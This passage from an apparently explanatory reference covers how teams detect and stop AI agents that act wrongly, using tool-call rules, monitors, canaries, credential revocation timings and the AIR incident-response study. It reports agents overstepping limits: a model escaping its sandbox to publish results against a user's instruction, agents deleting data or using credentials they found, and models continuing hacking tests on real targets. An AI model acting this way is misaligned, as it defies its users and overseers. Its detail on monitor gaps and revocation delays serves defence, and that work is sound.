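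Asking works only when the agent can tell from the context that something is missing, and it can't when a three-week-old inventory seems to answer the question. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts agents' responses to vague requests according to whether the agent asks, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no sign of having noticed. A stated assumption doesn't stop the agent, but other people can check it. If the harness made the agent list its assumptions before a deletion, the owner might notice "the inventory of three weeks ago is still correct".

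### Rules on tool calls

A rule can check every call in a fraction of a second, without relying on the agent to notice anything. SC Media publishes pseudocode for one such rule, which raises an alarm if any of four conditions is true. The examples in the table come from cases earlier in this reference.

| Condition | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The credential's source differs from the expected execution environment | Whether a key is in use where the company expects it | A coding agent uses a token meant for managing web addresses |
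| The tool is not in the "task envelope" | Whether the tool is on the list for this task | The price-list agent calls the publishing tool |
| Output volume exceeds the historical average plus three standard deviations | Whether the agent is producing far more than usual | A mail agent starts deleting everything |
| Downstream API calls exceed the delegation limit | Whether the agent's work sets off more requests to other systems than its assignment allows | One Terraform command deletes a whole platform |

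The condition on credentials fits PocketOS best, provided someone had recorded where Jer Crane's token belonged. The rule would also have had to hold the call, not just raise an alert.

For the volume condition, suppose a mail agent normally deletes 40 messages an hour, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the hourly count varies) of 10. The alarm threshold is 40 + 3 × 10 = 70 messages. An agent that deletes two messages a second passes it after 35 seconds if the system keeps a running count. If the system counts only at the end of each hour, the alarm could come almost an hour late.

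This condition cannot catch an agent that deletes 20 messages, all of them important, and a new agent has no history to compare with. Mistakes that have gone on for weeks become part of the average. If hourly counts followed a bell curve, about one in 740 would also exceed the threshold by chance, so a company that checks 200 agents every hour would get six or seven false alarms a day. Real counts are usually more uneven, so the number would probably be higher.

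The rule also depends on a detailed inventory of agents. SC Media acknowledges that most organisations don't have one, and suggests starting with the agents that handle high-stakes work.

If the harness doesn't look up the target itself, a rule can at least flag a destructive call that the agent made without a look-up. Qu and colleagues' test scenarios require this order: the agent has to list a folder before deleting a file in it. For the storage agent, the rule could require a query about that volume within the last minute, so the old inventory would not count.

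A look-up shows that the agent retrieved the information, not that it drew the right conclusion. In an example based on Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a search pattern and requested deletion of everything that matched. Because the agent had looked up the branches first, the rule would not have flagged the deletion, although the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. In another example, a user wrote "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the most similar name. A rule could flag any deletion whose target the user never named, but it would also flag much of the work people use agents for.

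Many written limits are too subtle for a permission pattern to enforce. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security rules that developers write in Claude Code's instruction files with the product's built-in controls. An automatic classifier found a matching control for 16.6% of the rules, but only about 35% of those matches agreed with people's labels on a sample of 180 items, so the true share is probably much lower. Enforcing "Never commit secrets", for example, requires reading a file's contents, while a permission pattern checks only names, commands and locations.

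### Monitors that read the run

A model-based monitor can read the content and also find harm in a sequence of calls that look acceptable one at a time. For instance, an agent might move 5,000 files by copying them and then deleting the originals. If the copying failed, each deletion is still a permitted call, and only the earlier error messages show that it destroys the last copy of a file.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that the company built after pausing internal use of a model designed to work for very long periods. The monitor checks whole trajectories for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false.

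In one of the earlier incidents, the user had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat service, but the model followed the benchmark's instructions to submit them publicly on GitHub. It took an hour to find a way out of its sandbox, so such a monitor would have had most of that hour to catch the attempt. OpenAI closed the public submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it and used the method.

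OpenAI tested the monitor and its other new safeguards by replaying a small set of past incidents. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, but the company gives no count. It judged all the missed actions to be low severity. One was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to end on that machine if it had not timed out first, so its low rating seems partly due to luck.

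OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. A monitor therefore needs the separately stored instructions as well, or it will be missing the same prohibition as the agent.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) defines two rates used to measure monitors. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that the monitor fails to flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Reducing one usually increases the other. The fast filter in Anthropic's check for Claude Code missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases of overreach but flagged 8.5% of ordinary calls. Adding the slower reasoning step raised the miss rate to 17% and lowered the false alarm rate to 0.4%, the figures given earlier.

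In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a user's request to "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the model's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a second-hand account of an experiment that found a much higher miss rate. Its deliberately ambiguous tasks placed things the agent was allowed to change next to similar things that were off-limits. The check missed 115 of 142 unauthorized actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 authorized ones (20%). Some of the missed actions skip the checking model by design, but the model still missed about 70% of the unauthorized actions it examined. Claude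 Opus graded the actions and people verified its verdicts. The result is compatible with Anthropic's lower miss rate, because Anthropic took its cases from daily use and this experiment tested cases near the boundary of what was allowed. For an instruction as vague as "old accounts", 81% may be the better estimate of the miss rate.

In live use, the automatic check stopped one of Anthropic's own agents from ending processes on roughly 2,000 machines' worth of containers (isolated units of running software). Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged for review, 2.4% of those with the automatic check and 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

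The evidence is mixed on how much a monitor should read. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls from its monitor, which performed worse on cases of overreach when it received them. But *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) found that, for agents that operate a computer through its screen, a monitor that read only the actions performed worst. The type of agent may explain the difference. A monitor can understand a command to delete a folder without further information, but it needs a picture of the screen to interpret a click at a certain point.

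That study also found that about half of the actions flagged by older monitors were fine, compared with about 10% at best for the new monitor it proposes. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39.4% to 57.9% of alarms from current monitors concerned safe runs. True and false alarms had similar risk scores, so a stricter cut-off would have discarded both. Yan, Gao and colleagues instead train a second model on runs that people have confirmed as safe, and use it to sort the alarms so that reviewers first see those most likely to be false. When reviewers could check only 5% of alarms, they found a third more false ones than with the best earlier method.

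A correct alarm can still come too late. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) measures detection delay as the share of a run's steps that the model completes before a correct alarm. In a run of 200 steps, a delay of 0.4 means an alarm at step 80, which could prevent the agent from deleting a storage volume at step 150 but not at step 60. The study tested its monitors on mathematics and conversations, not tool calls. A better measure for agents would count the harmful actions completed before the alarm.

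### Receiving systems, canaries and outside reports

Once a call has gone through, the best evidence is often in the system that received it. In the example of the four hundred trial payments, the agent's notes and the harness logs record a test, but the payment provider's records show real charges. An alert on any live charge from the test account would fire at the first payment.

According to the National Law Review, the US agencies recommend canaries to catch agents that go outside their intended boundaries. A canary is a decoy, such as a fake password or customer record, that no legitimate task requires, so any use of it raises an alarm. A fake token in the folder where the PocketOS agent found the real one might have exposed the agent's search for other credentials, if the agent had tried the fake one first.

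Canaries can also catch an agent that is working in the wrong place. If one of the 400 customer records in a live payment system is a decoy, an agent that charges customers in random order will reach it, on average, at around the 200th payment. With ten decoys, it will reach the first at around the 36th. Someone has to keep the decoys out of sales reports and mailings. Backup programs and file searches may also touch decoy files, so an alarm should go off when a fake password is used, not merely when the file containing it is opened.

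The agencies also want agents to have no access to the monitors or their logs. This helps prevent honest mistakes too, since an agent told to free disk space could easily delete old log files.

People outside the company are the last resort for detecting a problem, and in the recorded incidents outside organisations often did not know that an agent was involved. The agencies recommend a channel for incoming reports, which a company can test by sending a made-up complaint on a Saturday and timing how long it takes to reach someone who can stop an agent.

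### The earliest sign of each kind of failure

No single detector covers all four kinds of context failure. The table gives the earliest sign a team could see of each, using the hypothetical cases from the beginning.

| Kind of failure | Earliest visible sign | Detector | If it is missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost instruction | The text after compaction no longer contains the prohibition | A harness check that compares it with the stored instructions | A tool rule or monitor flags the call to publish |
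| Missing or stale fact | The agent requests a deletion without a recent look-up of that volume | A rule on tool calls | The payroll department finds its data gone |
| False belief about the environment | A test run uses a live credential or connects to a live address | A credential or network rule | A canary or the payment provider's log |
| Ambiguous instruction | The agent asks what "old" means, or states its assumption | The agent itself | A monitor that compares the request with the deletions |

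When an agent loses an instruction, signs of the loss can appear long before the harm. If compaction drops the prohibition at call 90 and the agent publishes the price list at call 200, the harness has 110 calls in which to restore it. With the stale inventory, the harness has only the moment between the request and the deletion. An ambiguous instruction is the hardest to catch with a rule because every call matches the words of the request.

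### Most alerts will be false

Harmful calls are rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day and 10 of them are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful calls raises 9 true alerts. If it also flags 1% of the 99,990 harmless calls, it raises about 1,000 false ones, so only about one alert in 112 is true.

An alert would arrive every 86 seconds, day and night. Reviewing them all would take almost 11 hours a day at 38.6 seconds each, the slowest median pace in the approval experiments described earlier. A real alert could wait in the queue while the agent kept working.

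| False alarm rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.4% | 400 | 2.2% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 47% |

These shares are far worse than those Yan and colleagues measured, where roughly half the alarms were true. This is probably because benchmarks contain many more unsafe runs than a normal working day does, so the share of correct alarms a vendor reports will usually be better than the share a customer sees.

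Checking fewer calls reduces false alerts more than modestly improving the monitor does. Anthropic classed 0.8% of agents' actions as irreversible. At that rate, 800 of the 100,000 calls would be irreversible. If all 10 harmful calls are among them and the monitor checks nothing else, a 1% false alarm rate produces about 8 false alerts alongside the 9 true ones. The rate would probably be higher for these calls, since even a legitimate deletion looks dangerous. At 10% there would be 79 false alerts, which one person could still review.

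False alarms matter more when they stop the agent automatically, because a long run has many chances to set one off. If each harmless call has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the chances are independent, 87% of runs with 200 harmless calls would stop at least once. At 0.4%, the figure is 55%. Actual sessions are often shorter, and many calls skip the check. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a refusal by the automatic check.

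The response to an alert should therefore depend on how reliable the alert is. The use of a fake password, or a live charge from a test account, has almost no innocent explanation, so either can justify stopping the agent at once. An alert from a model-based monitor is less reliable, so it is better to hold only the call it flagged. A false alarm then leads only to a retry or a short wait.

Whether to stop the whole run on a weaker alert depends on what the agent could destroy. With 1,000 false alerts for every 9 true ones, automatic stops are worthwhile only if one harmful call would do more harm than about 111 needless stops. If each needless stop wastes five minutes of work, 111 of them waste a little over nine hours. Losing a customer database does a company far more harm than that, but misfiling a few hundred documents probably doesn't.

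## Stopping the agent and limiting the damage

Once an alert justifies a stop, responders can interrupt a single run, disconnect a whole machine, or do something in between. Stronger steps cut off more of what the agent can do, but they also interrupt more harmless work, and some take effect far later than responders might expect.

Suppose an agent updates postal addresses in a company's customer database. It is working from an outdated file, so it replaces two correct addresses with wrong ones every second. It has started several sub-agents, each handling one country's addresses. A scheduler launches a new run every hour, and the database automatically emails every customer whose address changes.

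### Six steps of rising force

| Step | What it stops | What it leaves running | Time to take effect | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupt the run | Further calls from this run | Calls already sent, sub-agents, scheduled runs | Before the next call, if the harness checks between calls | The current task, which stays half done |
| Pause queued runs and similar agents | Repeats of the mistake | Runs already under way, unless the pause covers them | Seconds with one queue, longer with several schedulers | Work that healthy agents were due to do |
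| Switch tools to read-only or off | Changes through those tools | Changes by any other route, and reading if the tools stay on | At the next call, if a gateway enforces the switch | Every task that needs those tools |
| Revoke credentials | Calls that use the credential, from any machine | Unexpired tokens, other credentials | Seconds to hours, depending on the provider | Everything else that shares the credential |
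| Cut network access | The agent's traffic to other systems | Changes on its own machine, jobs that other systems have accepted | Usually seconds, though open connections may last longer | Other programs that use the same connection, perhaps including logging |
| Isolate the host | All contact between the machine and other systems, except the responders' own connection | Agents and jobs on other machines | Seconds to minutes | Everything else the machine does |

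Providers publish figures for revoking credentials. The other times are rough estimates, which a team has to check on its own systems.

Interrupting the run is the mildest step. The harness stops requesting actions from the model. A pause then keeps the scheduler from starting another run that repeats the mistake. The US agencies recommend automatically shutting down the affected trajectories and pausing similar agents, according to the National Law Review. When the cause is a context failure, the agents most likely to repeat it are those that read the same outdated file, even if they run on a different model. Pausing the queue is better than emptying it, because responders can review the waiting jobs later and release the harmless ones.

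The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, a government body, recommends turning tools off or making them read-only when an agent misuses them, and requiring approval for high-impact actions. With read-only tools, the address agent could still answer the sales staff's questions. Read-only access is not enough if the agent is disclosing data. The control that disables or restricts a tool has to be in the receiving system or in a gateway that every call passes through. If the harness only removes the tool from the description the model reads, a sub-agent with an older description may still be able to call it.

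Revoking credentials works wherever the agent runs, including on a vendor's servers, where the company can't interrupt the run or isolate the machine. TechRadar notes that ending a process achieves little while its tokens remain valid, since another process can use them. NIST's workshop report favours this approach, which limits what an agent is authorised to do instead of where it runs. But according to ExecutiveGov, the report says such "authorization-scoped containment" needs more attention, so companies will mostly have to work out the procedure themselves.

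If responders can undo further harm, they should take the mildest step likely to work and check whether it did. Otherwise, they should immediately take every step whose side effects the company can bear, and relax them once the agent has stopped. The address agent is sending emails that they can't take back, so they should interrupt it, pause the scheduler and block its access to the database within the same minute.

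Some of these steps can do serious harm themselves. Saul (2026), in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, warns that customers improvise containment during an incident and cause more damage than the attacker, because nobody has worked out which business functions depend on which component. The slides give no cases or figures, but Saul's team at AWS handles such incidents for customers around the clock. Saul proposes a decision tree for each component, listing the options, the harm each would do to the business, the harm of doing nothing, and who may accept that harm.

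For the address agent, the tree might show that interrupting the run does almost no harm. If the web shop uses the same database credential, revoking it would stop all orders. A responder who knows this beforehand will block the agent at the gateway instead. Without that knowledge, they may revoke the credential and close the shop by mistake.

NHI Mgmt Group's *Agentic AI Module Added To NHI Training Course* suggests separating the decision to contain the agent from the decision about how to keep the service running. This is sensible because the engineer on duty can stop the address agent at once while a sales manager works out who will correct addresses in the meantime.

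### How long revocation takes

Revoking a credential can take a long time to work because many services don't check with the issuer whether a credential is still valid. Commonly, an agent logs in and receives an access token, which it presents with every call, and a refresh token, which it exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. The receiving service checks the access token's signature and expiry time itself. Revoking the refresh token therefore prevents the agent from getting another access token but doesn't cancel the one it has.

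ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) describes the resulting gap in Microsoft's login service. After an administrator disables an account and revokes its refresh tokens, an existing access token can keep working for up to 90 minutes. In that time, the address agent could change another 10,800 records. Disabling the account may still be worthwhile, because earlier tests cited by ERNW found that it sometimes ended ordinary tokens early as well.

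Microsoft shortens the gap with continuous access evaluation (CAE), in which the login service notifies the receiving service directly to stop accepting an account's tokens. Microsoft aims for a near-real-time response but warns that it may take up to 15 minutes. ERNW measured the delay for people's accounts, with three runs per case. Most revocations took 10 to 40 seconds at SharePoint and Teams, while Exchange often took up to five minutes. At Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach much of a company's Microsoft data, the delay ranged from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event.

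Only 33 of the 740 Microsoft services whose tokens ERNW could inspect supported CAE. Azure Resource Manager and Azure Storage, which an agent might well use to delete a company's stored data, showed no sign of supporting it. A program must request a CAE token each time, and ERNW found that even Microsoft's own programs regularly requested ordinary ones.

Agents with their own accounts get less protection than people do. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, CAE for programs covers only requests to Microsoft Graph and excludes managed identities, which are accounts that Azure creates and maintains for a program. In *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals*, Michev describes deleting an application's identity and still being able to use its token almost a day later. This is a single undated observation,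 and Michev suspects a licensing restriction was involved.

CAE tokens can last up to 28 hours, compared with the usual one hour. Microsoft says this does not affect security because events such as disabling an account now end access, but that is true only if CAE covers the event and the receiving service is notified. ERNW found the longer lifetime at only seven of the 33 services, so the problem is limited, but a team should check which kind of token its agents hold.

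AWS can block a session before it expires because its services check permissions at each call. Otherwise, according to AWS, a session lasts an hour by default and up to 12 hours. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that attaches a rule to a role, which is a set of permissions that people and programs take on temporarily. The rule denies all requests from sessions that began before the button was pressed or within about 30 seconds afterward, to allow time for the rule to spread.

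The rule doesn't affect sessions that begin after those 30 seconds, so a harness that renews its session automatically will get its access back within the hour unless responders also remove its permission to assume the role. The rule doesn't cover long-term keys either. It also cuts off everyone using the role, so colleagues may lose unsaved work.

Responders can avoid disrupting colleagues by blocking a single session or identity, as AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* and *Use a Deny policy to revoke active user permissions* explain. The procedure in AWS's *Revoke active IAM role sessions created by permission sets* relies on a blocking rule that the company has set up beforehand. AWS also recommends automating nearly all of the steps. A script can finish them in seconds, while an engineer searching through menus might take several minutes.

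Removing an account from a group is a normal way to withdraw access, but it can be too slow in an emergency. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* says that a change in group membership typically takes several minutes to take effect, but can take hours or longer, and that removing a member is generally slower than adding one. Microsoft warns that the same kind of change can take up to a day.

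The delay can also vary greatly between credentials from the same provider. In ten trials, the security firm Aikido deleted Google API keys and kept sending requests with them. Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes* reports that the median key worked for about 16 minutes after deletion. Google's service account keys stop working in roughly five seconds, according to Hackread's *Deleted Google API Keys Remain Active up to 23 Minutes, Study Finds*. After deletion, an agent making two harmful calls a second would make about 10 more calls with a service account key and about 1,900 more with an API key. Google closed Aikido's report without a fix because it regards the delay as a known property of the system.

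| What responders do | Delay until access ends | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke refresh tokens at Microsoft, without CAE | Until the access token expires: 1 hour by default, up to 90 minutes | Microsoft, ERNW |
| Revoke access at Microsoft, with CAE | Up to 15 minutes; about 10 seconds to 5 minutes in most tests | Microsoft, ERNW |
| Change a group or access policy at Microsoft | Up to a day | Microsoft |
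| Revoke a role's sessions at AWS | About 30 seconds allowed for the rule to spread | AWS |
| Change an access policy at Google Cloud | Typically 2 minutes, possibly 7 or longer | Google Cloud |
| Remove an account from a group at Google Cloud | Typically several minutes, possibly hours or longer | Google Cloud |
| Delete a Google API key | Median about 16 minutes, up to 23 | Help Net Security |
| Delete a Google service account key | Roughly 5 seconds | Hackread |

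The providers' figures are meant for planning and are not guaranteed, and the independent tests are small. Even so, they show that responders should not rely on revocation alone when an agent acts quickly. Blocking the agent's calls at a gateway can take effect immediately, and revocation then prevents it from bypassing the gateway.

### What keeps running after a stop

A call that the agent has already sent can still go ahead after the run ends. If the address agent has asked the database to update 5,000 records in one call, interrupting the harness does not cancel the job, and someone has to cancel it in the database. Even if the harness never received a result, the database may have completed the update and replied to a process that no longer existed. Responders therefore need to check the database before anyone repeats or reverses the change.

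Some companies use a supervisor program that restarts any process that crashes. If a responder kills the address agent, the supervisor may start it again within seconds. Disabling the agent in the supervisor prevents this. The responder also needs to disable it in the scheduler.

Sub-agents usually run separately from the agent that started them, and many harnesses let them continue after it has stopped. They may also have different credentials. NHI Mgmt Group warns that revoking one session may leave other access routes open if agents share an account or work through a chain of sub-agents. It advises simultaneously revoking the parent identity and every credential issued under it. An agent may also have found a second credential, as happened at PocketOS, so responders should check the inventory for other credentials it could reach.

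The agent's changes can trigger further work that doesn't involve the agent. SC Media gives the example of a changed database record that triggers automated workflows, which spread the change to other systems before anyone detects the incident. At the company with the address agent, emails will keep going out until the mail queue is empty, and the warehouse system may copy the wrong addresses onto parcels an hour later. Responders can pause the outgoing mail and the warehouse's next import before they revoke anything.

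An agent can also leave behind something that acts later. TechRadar advises searching for new app authorisations, published packages, changes to code repositories, notes for other agents, and webhooks (instructions for a service to contact another system whenever a certain event occurs). The article is about intruding agents, but an agent that makes an honest mistake can leave the same things. For example, the address agent might have set up a webhook to correct each new customer's address as soon as it arrived. The webhook would keep applying the outdated file after the agent had stopped.

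Responders therefore need to verify that the harm has ended. The most direct method is to watch the receiving system for new changes. They can also repeat a harmless request with the revoked credential, such as reading one record, until the service refuses it. A single refusal is weak evidence because, according to Google Cloud, a change may take effect in some places before others. Aikido's testers waited until they had received no valid response for several minutes.

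Responders can't easily tell from the logs whether the stopped agent is still trying to connect or an unrelated program is using an old key, because Google groups requests made with any deleted API key under one label, "UNKNOWN".

### Finding the right identity

When one agent delegates work to another, the account in the log may not belong to the agent that caused the problem. Suppose a sales manager asks an assistant agent to tidy the customer data. The assistant passes the job to a data agent, which starts a sub-agent for the German addresses. The database log shows only the sub-agent's account.

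SC Media recommends tracing the chain of delegation backwards. Responders start with the credential of the acting agent and find out which agent or person dispatched it. They repeat this at each level until they reach a human authorisation. To do this, they need the agent's entry in the inventory, a record of who issued its credential and with what rights, a record of who dispatched it, and a log of each delegation. In the example, they would go from the German sub-agent to the data agent, then to the assistant, and then to the sales manager.

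Teams that skip this work may restrict the wrong identity or miss the original authorisation. If responders block only the German sub-agent, the data agent may treat the block as a failed task and start a replacement. If they stop only the assistant, the sub-agent may keep running with its own token.

SC Media suggests testing whether a company's systems can take any agent credential in active use and produce the complete chain of delegation from a human to the acting agent within two minutes. If they can't, SC Media expects the tracing to delay containment during a real incident. It doesn't explain why the limit is two minutes, but two hours would clearly be too long. A team can run the test on a few credentials picked at random. Those of shared service accounts will probably be the hardest to trace.

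At two records a second, the address agent would change another 240 records in two minutes. Responders should therefore block the credential making the changes as soon as they see it in the receiving system's log, unless that would also cut off something essential. They don't need to know why it is making the changes before they block it, but they should trace the chain afterwards to prevent a restart.

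### Stopping at once or at a safe point

Stopping an agent in the middle of an operation can leave data half changed. Saul lists this as a common containment problem, noting that killing an agent corrupts the state of the systems that depend on it. For instance, if an agent stops after withdrawing money from one account but before depositing it in another, the books no longer balance.

Many databases use transactions to protect against half-finished changes. A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the connection breaks before the agent confirms the transaction, the database discards the changes. But agents often work across several systems that share no transaction. If an agent stops after cancelling an order in the shop's software but before requesting a refund from the payment provider, the customer has neither the goods nor the money.

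A safe stopping point is a moment when the data is consistent. Suppose the address agent handles customers in batches of 100, writing all the new street names first and then all the postcodes. A batch takes 50 seconds. If responders stop the agent halfway through a batch, 100 customers have a new street and an old postcode. If they wait for the end of the batch, those customers have addresses that are wrong but consistent, and the database may send up to 100 more emails.

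Responders should decide whether to wait based on the harm the agent will do before it reaches the safe point. If that harm is reversible, they can let the agent continue, with a time limit after which they force a stop. If it is irreversible, they should stop the agent immediately and repair the half-changed data. They should stop the address agent immediately because the database sends emails that can't be recalled. If the database sent no emails and kept a history of every change, waiting 50 seconds would be reasonable.

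In rare cases, stopping the agent would itself do irreversible harm. For example, an agent that controls a crane should not lose control while a load is in the air. Responders then have to compare the harm of stopping the agent with the harm of letting it continue, and they can do this properly only if someone has worked out a safe stopping procedure in advance.

Responders can sometimes avoid the choice by suspending the process instead of killing it. The agent makes no further calls, but its memory stays intact, so they can later let it finish the step or kill the process. A suspended process may still hold a lock on database records, which makes other programs wait, and its connections will eventually time out. Suspension is therefore useful for a few minutes but not overnight.

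A stop should also be easy to undo in case it turns out to be unnecessary. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man advises that containment should be reversible and prioritize stopping ongoing harm. Disabling an account is slow to undo. Microsoft says that an account re-enabled right after being disabled typically takes 15 minutes to work again in SharePoint and Teams, and 35 to 40 minutes in Exchange. Pausing the run is therefore a better choice if the harm is minor and the alert doubtful.

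### Telling the agent to stop

The easiest way to stop an agent is to send it a message. This also lets the agent finish the current record, make no more changes and report how far it got. But the message is only more context. The model doesn't receive it until the harness passes it on, and may then misread it or give it too little weight. In the hacking tests, Anthropic's models sometimes continued even after they had noted in writing that a target was real.

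An outside stop doesn't depend on the model, but it can come at a bad moment for the data.

Sending the agent a message to stop is good enough as a first attempt if every further action it could take is reversible and someone is ready to stop it from outside within, say, 30 seconds. If any further action could be irreversible, the team should first stop the agent from outside. Teams should also find out what the stop button in their software does, since it may end the agent's loop or only send a message that says "stop".

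The message should ask the agent to stop, not to fix its mistakes. The address agent still has the outdated file in its context. If someone tells it to fix its mistakes, it may restore addresses from that file, or treat the remaining records as wrong and change those too.

### Automatic and human stops

A person can judge whether an alert makes sense and whether it is a bad moment to interrupt the agent, but agents can make hundreds of calls within seconds, according to SC Media. An automatic stop is faster, but it will sometimes interrupt legitimate work because of a false alarm.

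The choice depends on whether further harm is reversible and on how much the stop would disrupt.

| | Further harm is reversible | Further harm is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| The stop is easy to undo | Automatic pause, which a person reviews later | Automatic stop |
| The stop disrupts other work | A person decides, within a time limit | Automatic hold on the harmful action, while a person decides about the rest |

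The bottom right case is the hardest. Suppose an agent that runs a warehouse starts sending goods to the wrong customers. Stopping the whole agent would halt every delivery, but if it keeps running, the goods it sends out may never come back. An automatic control could hold new shipments at the loading bay while the agent continues to receive stock and answer queries. This gives a person time to check the orders. If nobody responds, the shipments should stay where they are, because a late delivery is easier to fix than a lost one.

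A company can also automate the steps for stopping an agent while leaving the decision to an engineer. A single button can interrupt the run, pause the scheduler and revoke the credentials, so the engineer doesn't have to find three different menus. This shortens the time between the decision and the stop taking effect, but not the time needed to decide.

Steps that affect only one agent, such as revoking a credential that only it uses, are the best candidates for full automation. Revoking a shared role or isolating a shared server on a false alarm can cause an outage, so in most cases a person with the authority to accept that risk should decide.

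### Evidence to save before the stop

Stopping an agent can destroy information that responders will want later. Some harnesses keep the current context only in memory, so it disappears when the process ends. A single-use machine may delete its disk when it shuts down, and a queue may discard its waiting calls.

A prepared script can save the most fragile items in a few seconds:

- the time and the identifiers of the run and its sub-agents
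- the current context, as the model received it
- the calls that are waiting or have not yet returned a result
- the names of the credentials in use, without the secret values

The National Law Review's summary of the US practices also mentions rejected actions and tool calls, which a log of completed actions would omit. The script should write everything where the agent can't change it. It can't fully copy a large disk in seconds, but it can stop the machine from deleting the disk. Suspending the process or disconnecting the machine preserves more than switching it off.

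If further harm is reversible, responders can let the script run for perhaps ten seconds before they stop the agent. The address agent would change 20 more records in that time, which is acceptable if the database keeps a history and somebody has already paused the emails. If the harm is irreversible and ongoing, they should stop the agent without waiting for the script. A harness that sends each input and tool call to separate storage as it happens largely avoids the conflict between preserving evidence and stopping the agent quickly, because the evidence is already stored when the alert arrives.

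## Tests of automatic detection, repair and undo

Stopping an agent leaves its changes in place. Researchers have started to test software that detects an agent's mistake, repairs the damage or reverses single actions without waiting for a person. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) describe *AIR* (Agent Incident Response) as the first incident response framework for agents. It runs inside the agent's own loop.

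### How AIR works

A developer gives AIR a set of rules, each with a trigger, a check and a remediate part. In the paper's main example, a user asks a coding agent to tidy a project folder and report on the system's configuration. The agent copies the computer's file of user accounts into an unprotected temporary folder. This rule covers the case:

| Part of the rule | Purpose | Content in the example |
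|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Names the tool whose use activates the rule | The tool that runs Python code |
| Check | Describes the harmful result in plain language | An unprotected folder now holds a copy of a sensitive file |
| Remediate | Describes the repair | Delete the copy, then confirm that no other sensitive files remain exposed |

After each tool call, AIR selects the rules whose trigger matches the tool. The agent's own model then decides whether the check applies, using the call's result, part of the recent history and the current system state, which it can look up. If it finds an incident, the agent makes the repair with its usual tools, and AIR ends the original task.

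Finally, the model writes a guardrail rule to prevent a repeat. AIR checks the agent's later plans against this rule before any tool call. In the example, the new rule blocks plans to copy files from system directories into users' folders.

### Results on three kinds of agent

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR with OpenAI's GPT-5 on a coding agent, an embodied agent that handles objects in a simulated environment, and a computer-use agent that works in a web browser. The tasks came from existing collections of risky situations, such as deleting sensitive files, putting a fork in a microwave or opening a phishing email. The agents refused or failed many tasks, so the results count only those that led to an incident. The table adds up the paper's figures for each risk category, and the percentages are shares of all incidents.

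| | Coding agent | Embodied agent | Computer-use agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 750 | 250 | 210 |
| Incidents | 567 | 143 | 47 |
| Detected | 542 (96%) | 143 (100%) | 44 (94%) |
| Repaired | All 122 that counted as repairable | 134 (94%) | 43 (91%) |
| Repeat prevented | 535 (94%) | 138 (97%) | 43 (91%) |

The totals support the abstract's claim that all three success rates exceed 90%, but detection was much weaker for some coding faults. AIR found 22 of 30 cases of biased code and 19 of 30 where the code lacked a default case to handle unexpected input. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to the agent often not writing the faulty code. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their method, which excludes tasks without an incident.

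People judged whether an incident had occurred and whether the repair had worked. The experiment compared AIR only with versions of itself that had a part removed, not with a rival system.

### False alarms and added time

AIR raised no false alarms in 50 safe tasks for the embodied agent. These tasks closely resembled the dangerous ones, for example with a potato in the microwave instead of a fork. With only 50 tasks, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. AIR also raised no false alarms in 35 safe browser tasks, but the agent failed 27 of them for unrelated reasons and may never have reached the steps where a rule could misfire. Xiao and colleagues report no false alarm test for the coding agent, the type most like those that deleted data at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club.

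| Average time in seconds | Coding agent | Embodied agent | Computer-use agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the incident | 6.9 | 8.6 | 11.7 |
| Repairing it | 10.5 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| Writing the guardrail rule | 49.3 | 94.0 | 36.3 |
| A safe task without AIR | Not reported | 27.4 | 64.8 |
| The same task with AIR | Not reported | 39.6 | 90.6 |

A detection delay of seven seconds is less harmful here than with a separate monitor, because the agent waits for the result of the check. A mail agent that deletes one message per call would delete only one in that time, rather than the 14 it could delete at two per second without waiting. But a single call to the Python tool can run a program that deletes 5,000 files, and the check would start only after all of them had been deleted.

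Waiting for the checks makes safe tasks take 40% to 44% longer. Xiao and colleagues suggest checking only code that contains risky commands, such as those that delete files, or running a smaller, faster model alongside the agent.

### Irreversible calls

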